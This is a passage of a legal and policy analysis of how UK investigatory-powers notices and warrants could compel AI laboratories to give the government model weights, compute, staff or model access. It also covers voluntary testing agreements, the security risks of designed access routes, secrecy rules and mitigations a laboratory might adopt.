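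The dispute would again be about proportionality. Most laboratories would probably agree to share the list if an agency asked for it for defence, but an agency that wanted it for attack would have to weigh the benefit against the public interest in secure telecommunication systems. Under the UK government's code, agencies should also submit newly discovered flaws to a GCHQ-led process that decides whether to disclose them. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees that process.

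Neither the warrant nor Schedule 3 would allow officials to stop the laboratory from reporting the flaws to the companies that can fix them. The duty of secrecy in section 132 covers the warrant, but it covers material obtained under the warrant only in a form that identifies it as obtained that way. The laboratory could therefore send a software maker the same report it would have sent anyway, provided it did not mention the warrant. Once the maker fixed the flaw and users installed the update, the agency's copy would lose most of its value for attacks.

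## National security notices and voluntary government access

A warrant might let officials copy a laboratory's files, but it would not make the laboratory run a model for GCHQ or lend it chips or engineers. A technical capability notice could not compel this help either, because every obligation in it must support warrants or data authorisations. The Home Secretary would have to use a national security notice, which section 252 of the Act describes in much broader terms.

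### What a national security notice can require

A national security notice requires an operator to take the specified steps that the minister "considers necessary in the interests of national security". Parliament has not approved a list of permitted obligations, and section 252(3), in *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, only gives examples. A notice may require an operator to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence service carry out its functions "more securely or more effectively". It may also require any conduct that helps deal with an emergency, or that facilitates what an intelligence service does under other Acts.

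A Judicial Commissioner must approve a national security notice, and the rules on its secrecy, review and expiry are the same as for a technical capability notice. The two kinds of notice otherwise differ considerably.

| | Technical capability notice | National security notice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Being able to help with warrants and data authorisations | National security |
| What it can require | Obligations listed in the 2018 Regulations | Any step the minister considers necessary, if it does not replace a warrant |
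| Who can receive it | Operators anywhere, and companies planning to become operators | Operators in the UK |
| Exemption for services with 10,000 persons or fewer | Yes, except for communications data | No |
| Government's share of the costs | Never nil | Never nil, and stated in the notice |

The missing exemption matters for DeepMind Technologies Limited, Google DeepMind's British company. It is probably exempt from most of what a technical capability notice can require, but it could receive a national security notice if it controls a telecommunication system in or from the UK. Google's American company can receive a technical capability notice but not a national security notice, which can go only to an operator in the UK.

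The *Notices regime code of practice* gives modest examples of what a notice might require. An operator might have to send an agency's messages by a safer route, keep a pool of trusted staff to maintain sensitive communications services, or refrain from doing something it would otherwise do. An emergency means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. None of the examples involves AI or research, but the code says a full list is impossible, partly because ministers need flexibility as communications technology changes.

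### The bar on replacing a warrant

Under section 252(5), the main purpose of a national security notice cannot be to make an operator do something that requires a warrant or authorisation. The Home Secretary therefore cannot use one to order an email company to hand over a suspect's messages. This restriction covers warrants and authorisations under the 2016 Act, the Intelligence Services Act 1994, and the two Acts of 2000 that govern informants and undercover officers in the UK and Scotland. It does not cover court orders that the police obtain under other laws.

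Section 252(4) deals with steps that are incidental to the main purpose. In the code's example, an operator provides a service to the government that partly involves obtaining communications data. The notice can require the service, but officials still need a separate authorisation for the data.

The bar on using a notice in place of a warrant may not protect a laboratory's weights. A company does not normally need a warrant to copy its own file and give it to the government, so a notice requiring it to do so would not obviously replace one. The laboratory's best argument against an equipment interference warrant is that an owner who hands over its own file is not "interfering" with anything. If a court accepted that argument, the laboratory could hardly resist a notice by claiming that the same act required a warrant.

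The code helps the laboratory more than the Act does. Under the code, a notice cannot have as its main purpose conduct that "could be authorised" by a warrant, even if a warrant is not strictly necessary. Officials who apply for a notice must also explain why no other power would achieve the same result. The code cannot narrow the Act, but ministers must have regard to it, and a Judicial Commissioner would probably ask why a minister had departed from it.

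### Computing time, expert help and use of a model

The bar restricts the government even less if it wants a laboratory's services, because a company doesn't need a warrant to lend its chips or staff.

Computing time is a "facility" in the ordinary sense of the word. If GCHQ needed several thousand chips for two weeks to search government software for flaws during a cyberattack, a notice could require a British company that had them to provide them. DeepMind Technologies does not have them.

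The minister might instead order DeepMind's British company to run GCHQ's software on a cluster abroad that the company's London staff can control. Unlike section 253, section 252 does not mention acts outside the UK, so the company could argue that a national security notice covers only what it does in Britain. The minister would answer that an engineer who types a command in London is acting in Britain, even if the chips are abroad. Even if the minister won, Google's staff in California could cut off the London company's access to the cluster.

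**Expert help** is closer to the code's own examples, which include requiring an operator to maintain a pool of trusted staff. A minister could ask a laboratory to assign engineers to help MI5 examine a model found on a terrorist's computer. The duty to comply falls on the company, however, and an engineer who objected could resign. The minister would also have to choose the right company, which might be Google's British subsidiary rather than DeepMind Technologies.

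A national security notice could fill a gap in the hacking powers, which do not require researchers to explain their work. Officials who had obtained a model's weights with a warrant might want the laboratory's engineers to show them how to run it. The laboratory could object that section 252(3) allows a notice to facilitate what an agency does under enactments "other than this Act", which suggests that help with the Act's own warrants must come from its other provisions. But a minister would rely on the example about making an agency more effective, which has no such exception.

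**Use of an unreleased model** fits the wording best. If a laboratory has a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, giving GCHQ an account would be a service that clearly makes it more effective. The laboratory would keep the weights on its own servers and could limit how many people used the model.

The minister's decision would be harder if the agency wanted a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. The laboratory might have to create that version specially, and a thief could do more harm with it than with the ordinary one. Under the code, an application for a notice must include an assessment of the risk to the operator's systems and services.

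It is also less clear that a notice could require access for the AI Security Institute, because the institute is not an intelligence service. The minister would have to rely on the general power to require steps in the interests of national security.

Section 252(8) treats conduct that a notice requires as "lawful for all purposes". If a contract with Google prohibited DeepMind Technologies from giving outsiders access to a model, a British court could not hold DeepMind liable for obeying a notice, but the section would not bind an American court.

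### How broadly a court might read section 252

No court appears to have publicly interpreted section 252, so the arguments about its limits are inferences from its wording and from other laws.

The Act's wording supports a broad reading of the power to issue national security notices. The minister decides which steps are necessary, the listed examples of steps are not exhaustive, and the Act does not limit the steps to communications. A judge reviews the minister's decision, but only on judicial review principles.

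Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced, let ministers give communications companies secret directions in the interests of national security. The intelligence agencies used these directions for years to collect communications data in bulk, which the government admitted only in November 2015. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2016 that section 94 allowed the practice, but that the system had breached the right to privacy while it remained secret. Section 252(5) of the 2016 Act prevents national security notices from being used for this bulk collection, because the agencies now need a warrant for it.

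A laboratory would argue that Parliament cannot have meant to let a minister demand almost any service from almost any company with a computer network. On the broadest reading, the Home Secretary could order a pharmaceutical company to develop a drug for MI6 because its staff have email. The code supports a narrower reading, since it requires every notice to specify the telecommunications services or systems to which its obligations apply. A court could conclude that the steps a notice requires must relate to those services.

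The laboratory could also compare section 252 with powers that Parliament limited more carefully. Parliament's control over the obligations in a technical capability notice would achieve little if a minister could impose the same obligations through section 252. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers requisition property in an emergency, but only through public regulations that lapse seven days after being laid before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. It would be surprising if section 252 let a minister do much the same in secret, for two years at a time, with one judge's approval.

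These arguments are strong enough that a court would probably look for some limit. It might accept an order to let the government temporarily use a chatbot company's existing model during a serious cyberattack, since the section expressly covers emergencies and services for the agencies. It would be more likely to reject a standing order that a laboratory's researchers work on government projects. An order to hand over weights would be hard to defend on the narrower reading, because the government would be taking the company's property instead of using its service.

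### What the laboratories provide by agreement

The government has so far obtained access to frontier models mainly by asking companies for it. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI. They test models for dangerous capabilities and try to defeat their safeguards, often before release. The institute advertises "priority access to top models" when it recruits staff. But it cannot compel a company to share a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that changing this would require legislation. The paper does not discuss section 252.

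The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the most specific published promise, that Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not define technical access or mention model weights. It lasts for 36 months and is not legally binding. The government made the agreement with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, not DeepMind Technologies, and it probably could not give Google LLC a national security notice.

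A second, more technical agreement covers research. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Google DeepMind (2025) says it will share access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas". This could include letting the institute's researchers inspect a model's inner workings on the company's own computers, but the company does not promise to give them a copy of the model.

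OpenAI's commitments are looser. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, the two sides will work together to understand security risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, but that part of the memorandum does not mention weights. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with a shared intention to foster responsible development. Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services* reports that Anthropic and the institute will also continue their joint research on AI capabilities and security risks.

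These arrangements depend heavily on goodwill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed the DeepMind memorandum in December 2025, and by July 2026 peers were questioning ministers about the department's disbandment (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Demis Hassabis, who signed for the company as chief executive, has since given up that title. A voluntary arrangement is easier to neglect than a binding contract once the people who negotiated it have moved on.

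### When the White House asked laboratories to wait

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the companies were American and the aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and made it available only to a group of American organisations.

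The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" access, and that the institute was testing the latest models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

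A national security notice would have helped little during those 17 days. The minister could not have given one to an American parent company, and a British subsidiary can provide only a model that its own staff can access. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If Washington applied a similar rule to employees, many researchers in London might lose access, and a British notice could not restore it.

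Compulsion would also subject the parent company to conflicting demands from two governments. The company could avoid this by keeping its newest models off its London systems, which would leave the institute worse off than before and make London less useful as a research base.

### Why compel what a laboratory already offers?

As long as a laboratory cooperates, a minister would struggle to show that a notice was necessary. Cooperation is also more useful than an order, because engineers who want the tests to succeed can explain an odd result or point out a weakness that the testers missed. A company acting under an order has little reason to do more than the order requires.

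A minister might still prefer a notice in some circumstances. A laboratory could withdraw access during an emergency, or allow safety testing but refuse to let an intelligence agency use its model for operations. The agency might also want to keep its use of the model secret, and a notice imposes a duty of secrecy that a voluntary memorandum does not.

A cooperative laboratory might ask for a notice. It would receive a contribution to its costs and have a legal defence in Britain if a customer or business partner accused it of breaching confidentiality. If staff objected to working with an intelligence agency, managers with permission to discuss the notice could tell them that the law required it. The public could not easily distinguish such an arrangement from one that the company had resisted.

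### Investment controls and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can examine the acquisition of a laboratory or its technology if it may threaten national security, and can block the deal or attach conditions. The Act covers purchases of companies and of assets such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets, and probably also model weights. A minister could therefore stop a British laboratory from selling its weights to a company linked to a hostile state, but could not use the Act to demand a copy for the government when there was no deal. The Act applies only to deals since November 2020, so it does not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014.

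A minister who approved a future takeover might require the buyer to keep giving British officials access to the laboratory's models. The condition would have to be a necessary and proportionate response to a security risk created by the takeover, so it could not give officials general permission to use frontier models.

Parliament may also create a more direct power. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The following month, Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals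 and power companies.

Accounts of that amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith's critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), describes much broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. According to Smith, the Bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The two descriptions are compatible if the clause is broad and ministers intend to use only part of it at first.

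Even after the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" as one of ten gaps in British law. The committee, which reported on 18 November, also found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before its release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether the model is safe. This suggests that MPs who studied the subject did not see section 252 as a solution, though it does not settle what the section means.

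If Parliament creates an open power to test models, ministers will find it harder to justify using section 252 for the same purpose, because officials must explain in each application why another power would not be enough. Secret notices under section 252 would then be useful mainly for operational help to the intelligence agencies, which a public testing regime would not provide.

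## Security risks and secrecy for the laboratories

If a notice required a laboratory to maintain access for officials to its users' data or its models, the laboratory would have to prevent anyone else from using that access. It would also have to keep the notice secret, possibly even from some of the people responsible for its security.

### Why a way in for officials may help other people

Technology companies and security experts have long warned that criminals and hostile states will exploit any weakness a government requires. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, made this argument to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in June 2025 and warned of a "dangerous precedent". According to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action on encryption* (2025), the Tribunal did not let WhatsApp join the campaign groups' case.

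Suppose a messaging company builds a system that can copy any customer's messages. The software may contain mistakes, and a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive one of the several engineers needed to run it. The system is also worth attacking, because anyone who controls it can read any customer's messages and see whose messages the police are already copying. If the company had kept end-to-end encryption, an intruder on its servers would have found only data that nobody there could read.

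### The attacks on American wiretap systems

The best evidence comes from the United States, where the law requires phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. In 2024, American investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into many of these companies. The group had breached at least nine American providers and dozens elsewhere, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The hackers got into several companies' "lawful intercept" systems, which hold wiretap requests.

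The FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The hackers had also stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

In 2026, hackers breached the FBI's own surveillance systems through a commercial internet supplier. It is unclear whether Salt Typhoon was involved. CPO Magazine points out that a foreign spy agency can learn from a list of wiretaps which of its agents the FBI has identified.

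These attacks show that hostile states want to get into wiretap systems and sometimes succeed, but not that the hackers first entered the networks through those systems. A senior FBI official described the systems as one of several targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The networks also had more general weaknesses. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that about four years earlier the US government was warned that such weaknesses had created a "perilous" situation.

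Good security can limit the damage, even at a company that has to support wiretaps. T-Mobile largely escaped harm because it noticed the hackers early. Its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the cable to the compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

The attacks are better evidence for keeping end-to-end encryption than for abolishing wiretap systems. Even without a wiretap system, a phone company can listen to ordinary calls and read ordinary texts, and so can an intruder with enough access to its network. The intruder could not read end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the users' phones can decrypt them.

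### From messages to model weights

A laboratory must be able to decrypt its model weights to run the model, whereas Apple cannot read a backup under Advanced Data Protection. The laboratory protects the weights mainly by limiting who can copy them. A notice would add another way to copy them, which would weaken that protection but not end it.

How much a notice weakened the laboratory's security would depend largely on how quickly officials wanted a copy of the weights. In the earlier example, three people in different countries had to approve every export of the weights. If a notice required delivery within a day, the laboratory might have to let one engineer in London approve an export alone, and a spy would then have to deceive one person instead of three. If the notice allowed a month, the laboratory could probably keep its existing rules and plan how it would respond to a warrant.

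A single theft of a model's weights would do far more damage than a single theft of messages. A hacker who misuses a wiretap system has to choose which accounts to copy, and the company may notice before the hacker has copied many. A model's weights are a single file, so one successful copy gives the thief the whole model. A company can also replace stolen encryption keys, but a laboratory cannot change a stolen copy of its model.

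Officials would have to protect any copy of a model they received, and a whole model could fit on a single storage drive. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (IPCO, 2025) shows that MI5 and GCHQ could not find a considerable number of laptops, tablets and USB sticks. Some may have held top secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. Inspectors blamed poor records of who had which device, and the agencies have since tightened their procedures.

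No one is known to have stolen a model's weights through an access route built for a government, so this part of the argument relies on a comparison with phone networks.

### The case for designed access

Supporters of these powers reply that a company can safely build a carefully designed way in. Schedule 3 of *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* can require a system that lets an auditor check that officials obtained only what the warrant covered. Under the *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)*, a company should divide sensitive tasks among its staff, remove people's access when they leave and install security updates on an agreed timetable. A notice can require regular independent security tests of interception systems.

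These rules suit messages better than model weights. The security standards in Schedule 3 protect the secrecy of warrants but don't protect the model itself. Under the code, companies should also keep regular backups. That makes sense for intercepted emails, but every backup of a model's weights is another copy that the company has to protect.

Requiring a separate warrant each time protects messages well, because a warrant for one suspect does not cover other people's messages. It protects model weights much less, because the first warrant would give officials the whole file. The requirement does not protect either messages or weights from theft.

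Two technical officials at GCHQ, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, made the best-known case for designed access in 2018. They suggested that a messaging company could add an official to a suspect's encrypted chat without the other participants knowing. The messages would stay encrypted, and the official's device could decrypt them like any other member's. Critics objected that the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the chat, so nobody could fully trust it.

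Martin recalls that the officials also said the details of any such scheme would probably become public anyway. If so, engineers have to make it safe even against attackers who know how it works. They are more likely to succeed if outside experts can check for mistakes, but the secrecy of notices makes this difficult.

For a laboratory, the closest equivalent would be to let officials examine a model on the laboratory's own computers, with staff watching and no way to copy it. This would add far less risk than a quick way to export the weights, and it would be enough for most purposes a minister could plausibly give.

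### What the Commissioner has reported

IPCO's latest annual report covers 2024 and has a short passage on notices. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, would neither confirm nor deny that any national security notice existed. He was satisfied that officials had the right policies to ensure that any such notice would be necessary and would not directly intrude on anyone's privacy.

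Leveson welcomed the Tribunal's decision in April 2025 to make the bare facts of Apple's case public, but he objected to calling lawful access a "backdoor", because officials cannot obtain any data under a technical capability notice without separate authorisation, which his office oversees. He is right about the law, but critics use the word to mean a technical weakness, which a hacker could exploit without authorisation. Leveson also heads the judges who approve notices, so he was partly defending his own office's work.

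The passage does not give the number of notices. In June 2025 the Conservative MP David Davis called on the Home Office to tell Parliament how many it had issued, according to Computer Weekly. Leveson welcomed the new requirement to renew notices every two years, writing that notices whose details rarely change might "not otherwise come to our attention".

There is good evidence that the Commissioner is independent. When the Foreign Secretary refused to show his inspectors some documents in July 2024, Leveson challenged the decision and got them from the next Foreign Secretary that September. He also called it "unacceptable" that the Home Office had no full plan for replacing the ageing computer system that police forces use to manage intercepted material.

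Leveson's office has limited resources, though. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024, but its budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4%, to £15.3 million. He warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

Since the 2024 amendments, telecommunications operators have had to tell the Commissioner about personal data breaches connected with these powers. Model weights may not count as personal data, so a laboratory might not have to report their theft under this rule. However, a notice can separately require the laboratory to report security incidents to the Home Office.

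### Who may know about a notice

Under section 255(8), a company given a technical capability or national security notice must not disclose its existence or contents to "any other person" without the Home Secretary's permission. The ban also covers anyone "employed or engaged" for the company's business, such as an engineer or a contractor. Section 258A(8) sets the same rule for notification notices. The Home Office says the notices are secret because criminals might otherwise switch to another company and because publicity might harm the recipient's business.

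Breaking the ban on disclosing a notice is not a crime under section 255. The Home Secretary can ask a court for an injunction, although not always against a company abroad, but an injunction would achieve little once a newspaper had reported the notice.

The ban on disclosure in section 255(8) starts only when the Home Secretary gives the notice, so it does not stop a British subsidiary from talking to its parent during the consultation beforehand. But officials might ask for a confidentiality agreement before they reveal anything, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 could cover what they say in confidence. A laboratory would do well to use the consultation to agree with officials on a list of people it may tell later.

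The code gives examples of people whom the Home Secretary might let a company tell. The last column is partly inference.

| Who the laboratory wants to tell | Is permission needed? | Is permission likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | No | Not applicable |
| Outside lawyer, for a legal case | Yes | Yes, the code lists lawyers |
| Parent company | Yes | Yes, if it runs the systems |
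| Safety auditor | Yes | Uncertain, the code does not mention auditors |
| AI Security Institute | Yes | Uncertain, it is neither a regulator nor clearly an oversight body |
| Another government | Yes | Depends on politics |

A parent company is legally separate from its subsidiary, and neither the Act nor the code makes an exception for companies in the same group. DeepMind Technologies would therefore need permission to tell Google in California about a notice. The Home Secretary would have good reason to agree if Google controlled the servers, because the British company could do little without Google's help. The code's examples of permitted disclosure include telling a system operator who helps to carry out a notice, and telling another operator whose services the notice is likely to affect. But permission might cover only a few engineers and lawyers, leaving most of Google's executives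 unaware of the notice.

Keeping a notice secret could mislead **safety auditors**. Suppose a laboratory hires an outside firm to confirm that nobody can export its weights without three approvals, but a notice has created a faster route. The laboratory could not tell the firm about the notice without permission. The Act forbids disclosure but does not require false statements, so the laboratory could cancel the audit or exclude that part of its systems, though either might make the auditors suspicious. If it let them sign an inaccurate report, customers and other governments would rely on a safeguard that no longer worked as described.

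A laboratory security team that did not know about the notice might find the export route, mistake it for a break-in and shut it down.

When Britain lets a company tell another government about a notice, it can set different limits for different parts of that government. It let Apple brief the US administration but restricted what the company could tell Congress.

### What other companies have said

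Senator Ron Wyden's office asked several American companies in 2025 whether they had received notices. Apple and Google each replied that British law would forbid them to disclose a notice if they had one, according to Wyden's letter to the Director of National Intelligence (Wyden, 2025). Meta replied in March that it had not received "an order to backdoor our encrypted services".

The day after Wyden's letter, Google gave a clearer answer. A spokesman told the Washington Post, "We haven't received a Technical Capabilities Notice" (also published in Stars and Stripes, 2025). Google could say this because the ban on disclosure applies only to companies that have a notice.

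Google's initial refusal to deny receiving a notice alarmed members of Congress, who suspected that Britain had made demands of several American companies, according to The Record's *Google refuses to deny it received encryption order from UK government*. The refusal turned out to be poor evidence of a notice, since Apple gave the same reply and had one, while Google later denied having one. A company may refuse to answer simply because, if it denied having a notice one year, its silence the next year would suggest that it had since received one.

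Google's denial covers only the period up to July 2025 and does not mention national security notices or notification notices. Meta's concerns only its encrypted services, so it would still be true if the company had a notice about data it can already read. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether it has received any kind of notice.

### What a laboratory could do in advance

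A laboratory has the most freedom before it receives any notice, because the Investigatory Powers Act does not require it to keep its data or models where officials can access them. Later, the freeze on changes during a review could block a move abroad, and a notification notice could require the laboratory to tell the government before it moves.

**Keeping weights and keys outside the UK** would put the files themselves beyond the reach of officials searching a British building. It would also help a foreign parent, because a British court cannot enforce a notice about equipment interference against a company abroad. The British Embassy told Wyden's office that the Act cannot force American companies to copy existing data held in the United States to Britain, but did not deny that the Act could make them store new data in Britain. The exchange concerned customers' data, but a laboratory might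 worry that the same reasoning would apply to its next model.

Keeping only the decryption keys abroad would achieve less. A British server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a readable copy would exist in its memory. The kind of hardware used for confidential inference could make that copy harder to extract.

Research would become moderately harder. Researchers in London can use computers in America, but studying a model's inner workings can produce enormous amounts of data, so they would have to do much of the analysis there too. The laboratory also could not run its best models in British data centres, which would put off hospitals and banks that want their data to stay in the country. Anyone seeking the weights could still try to get them through London staff able to copy them remotely, and users' conversations would be no safer from an interception warrant.

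**Letting London staff use models without copying them** would close most of that gap. Researchers would send experiments to an internal service that returns results but never the weights. The laboratory could limit how much data leaves the service. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte model would take 200 days to copy.

The people who control those limits would have to work outside Britain, since a London engineer who could remove them might have to do so under a warrant. London would lose some senior engineering jobs. Safety researchers would be affected more than most, because they often need to alter or measure a model in ways nobody planned for, and they would have to wait for colleagues abroad to add each new tool. Officials could still seek the research notes, code and vulnerability findings held in London. Even so, this looks like the best of the three options, because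 the same limits protect the weights from thieves and dishonest employees.

A laboratory that refused to build services it could not defend would mainly protect its users, and its model's weights would be no safer. It might delete conversations after a few days or decide against an assistant that listens all the time. Investigators could then obtain only recent and new conversations, but the laboratory's researchers would lose records that help them find misuse and study the model's mistakes.

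The laboratory could also promise publicly to withdraw a service rather than weaken it. When Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain, it repeated that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. If a laboratory had made such a promise and then withdrew an encrypted service from Britain without explanation, its users could guess that it had received a technical capability notice.
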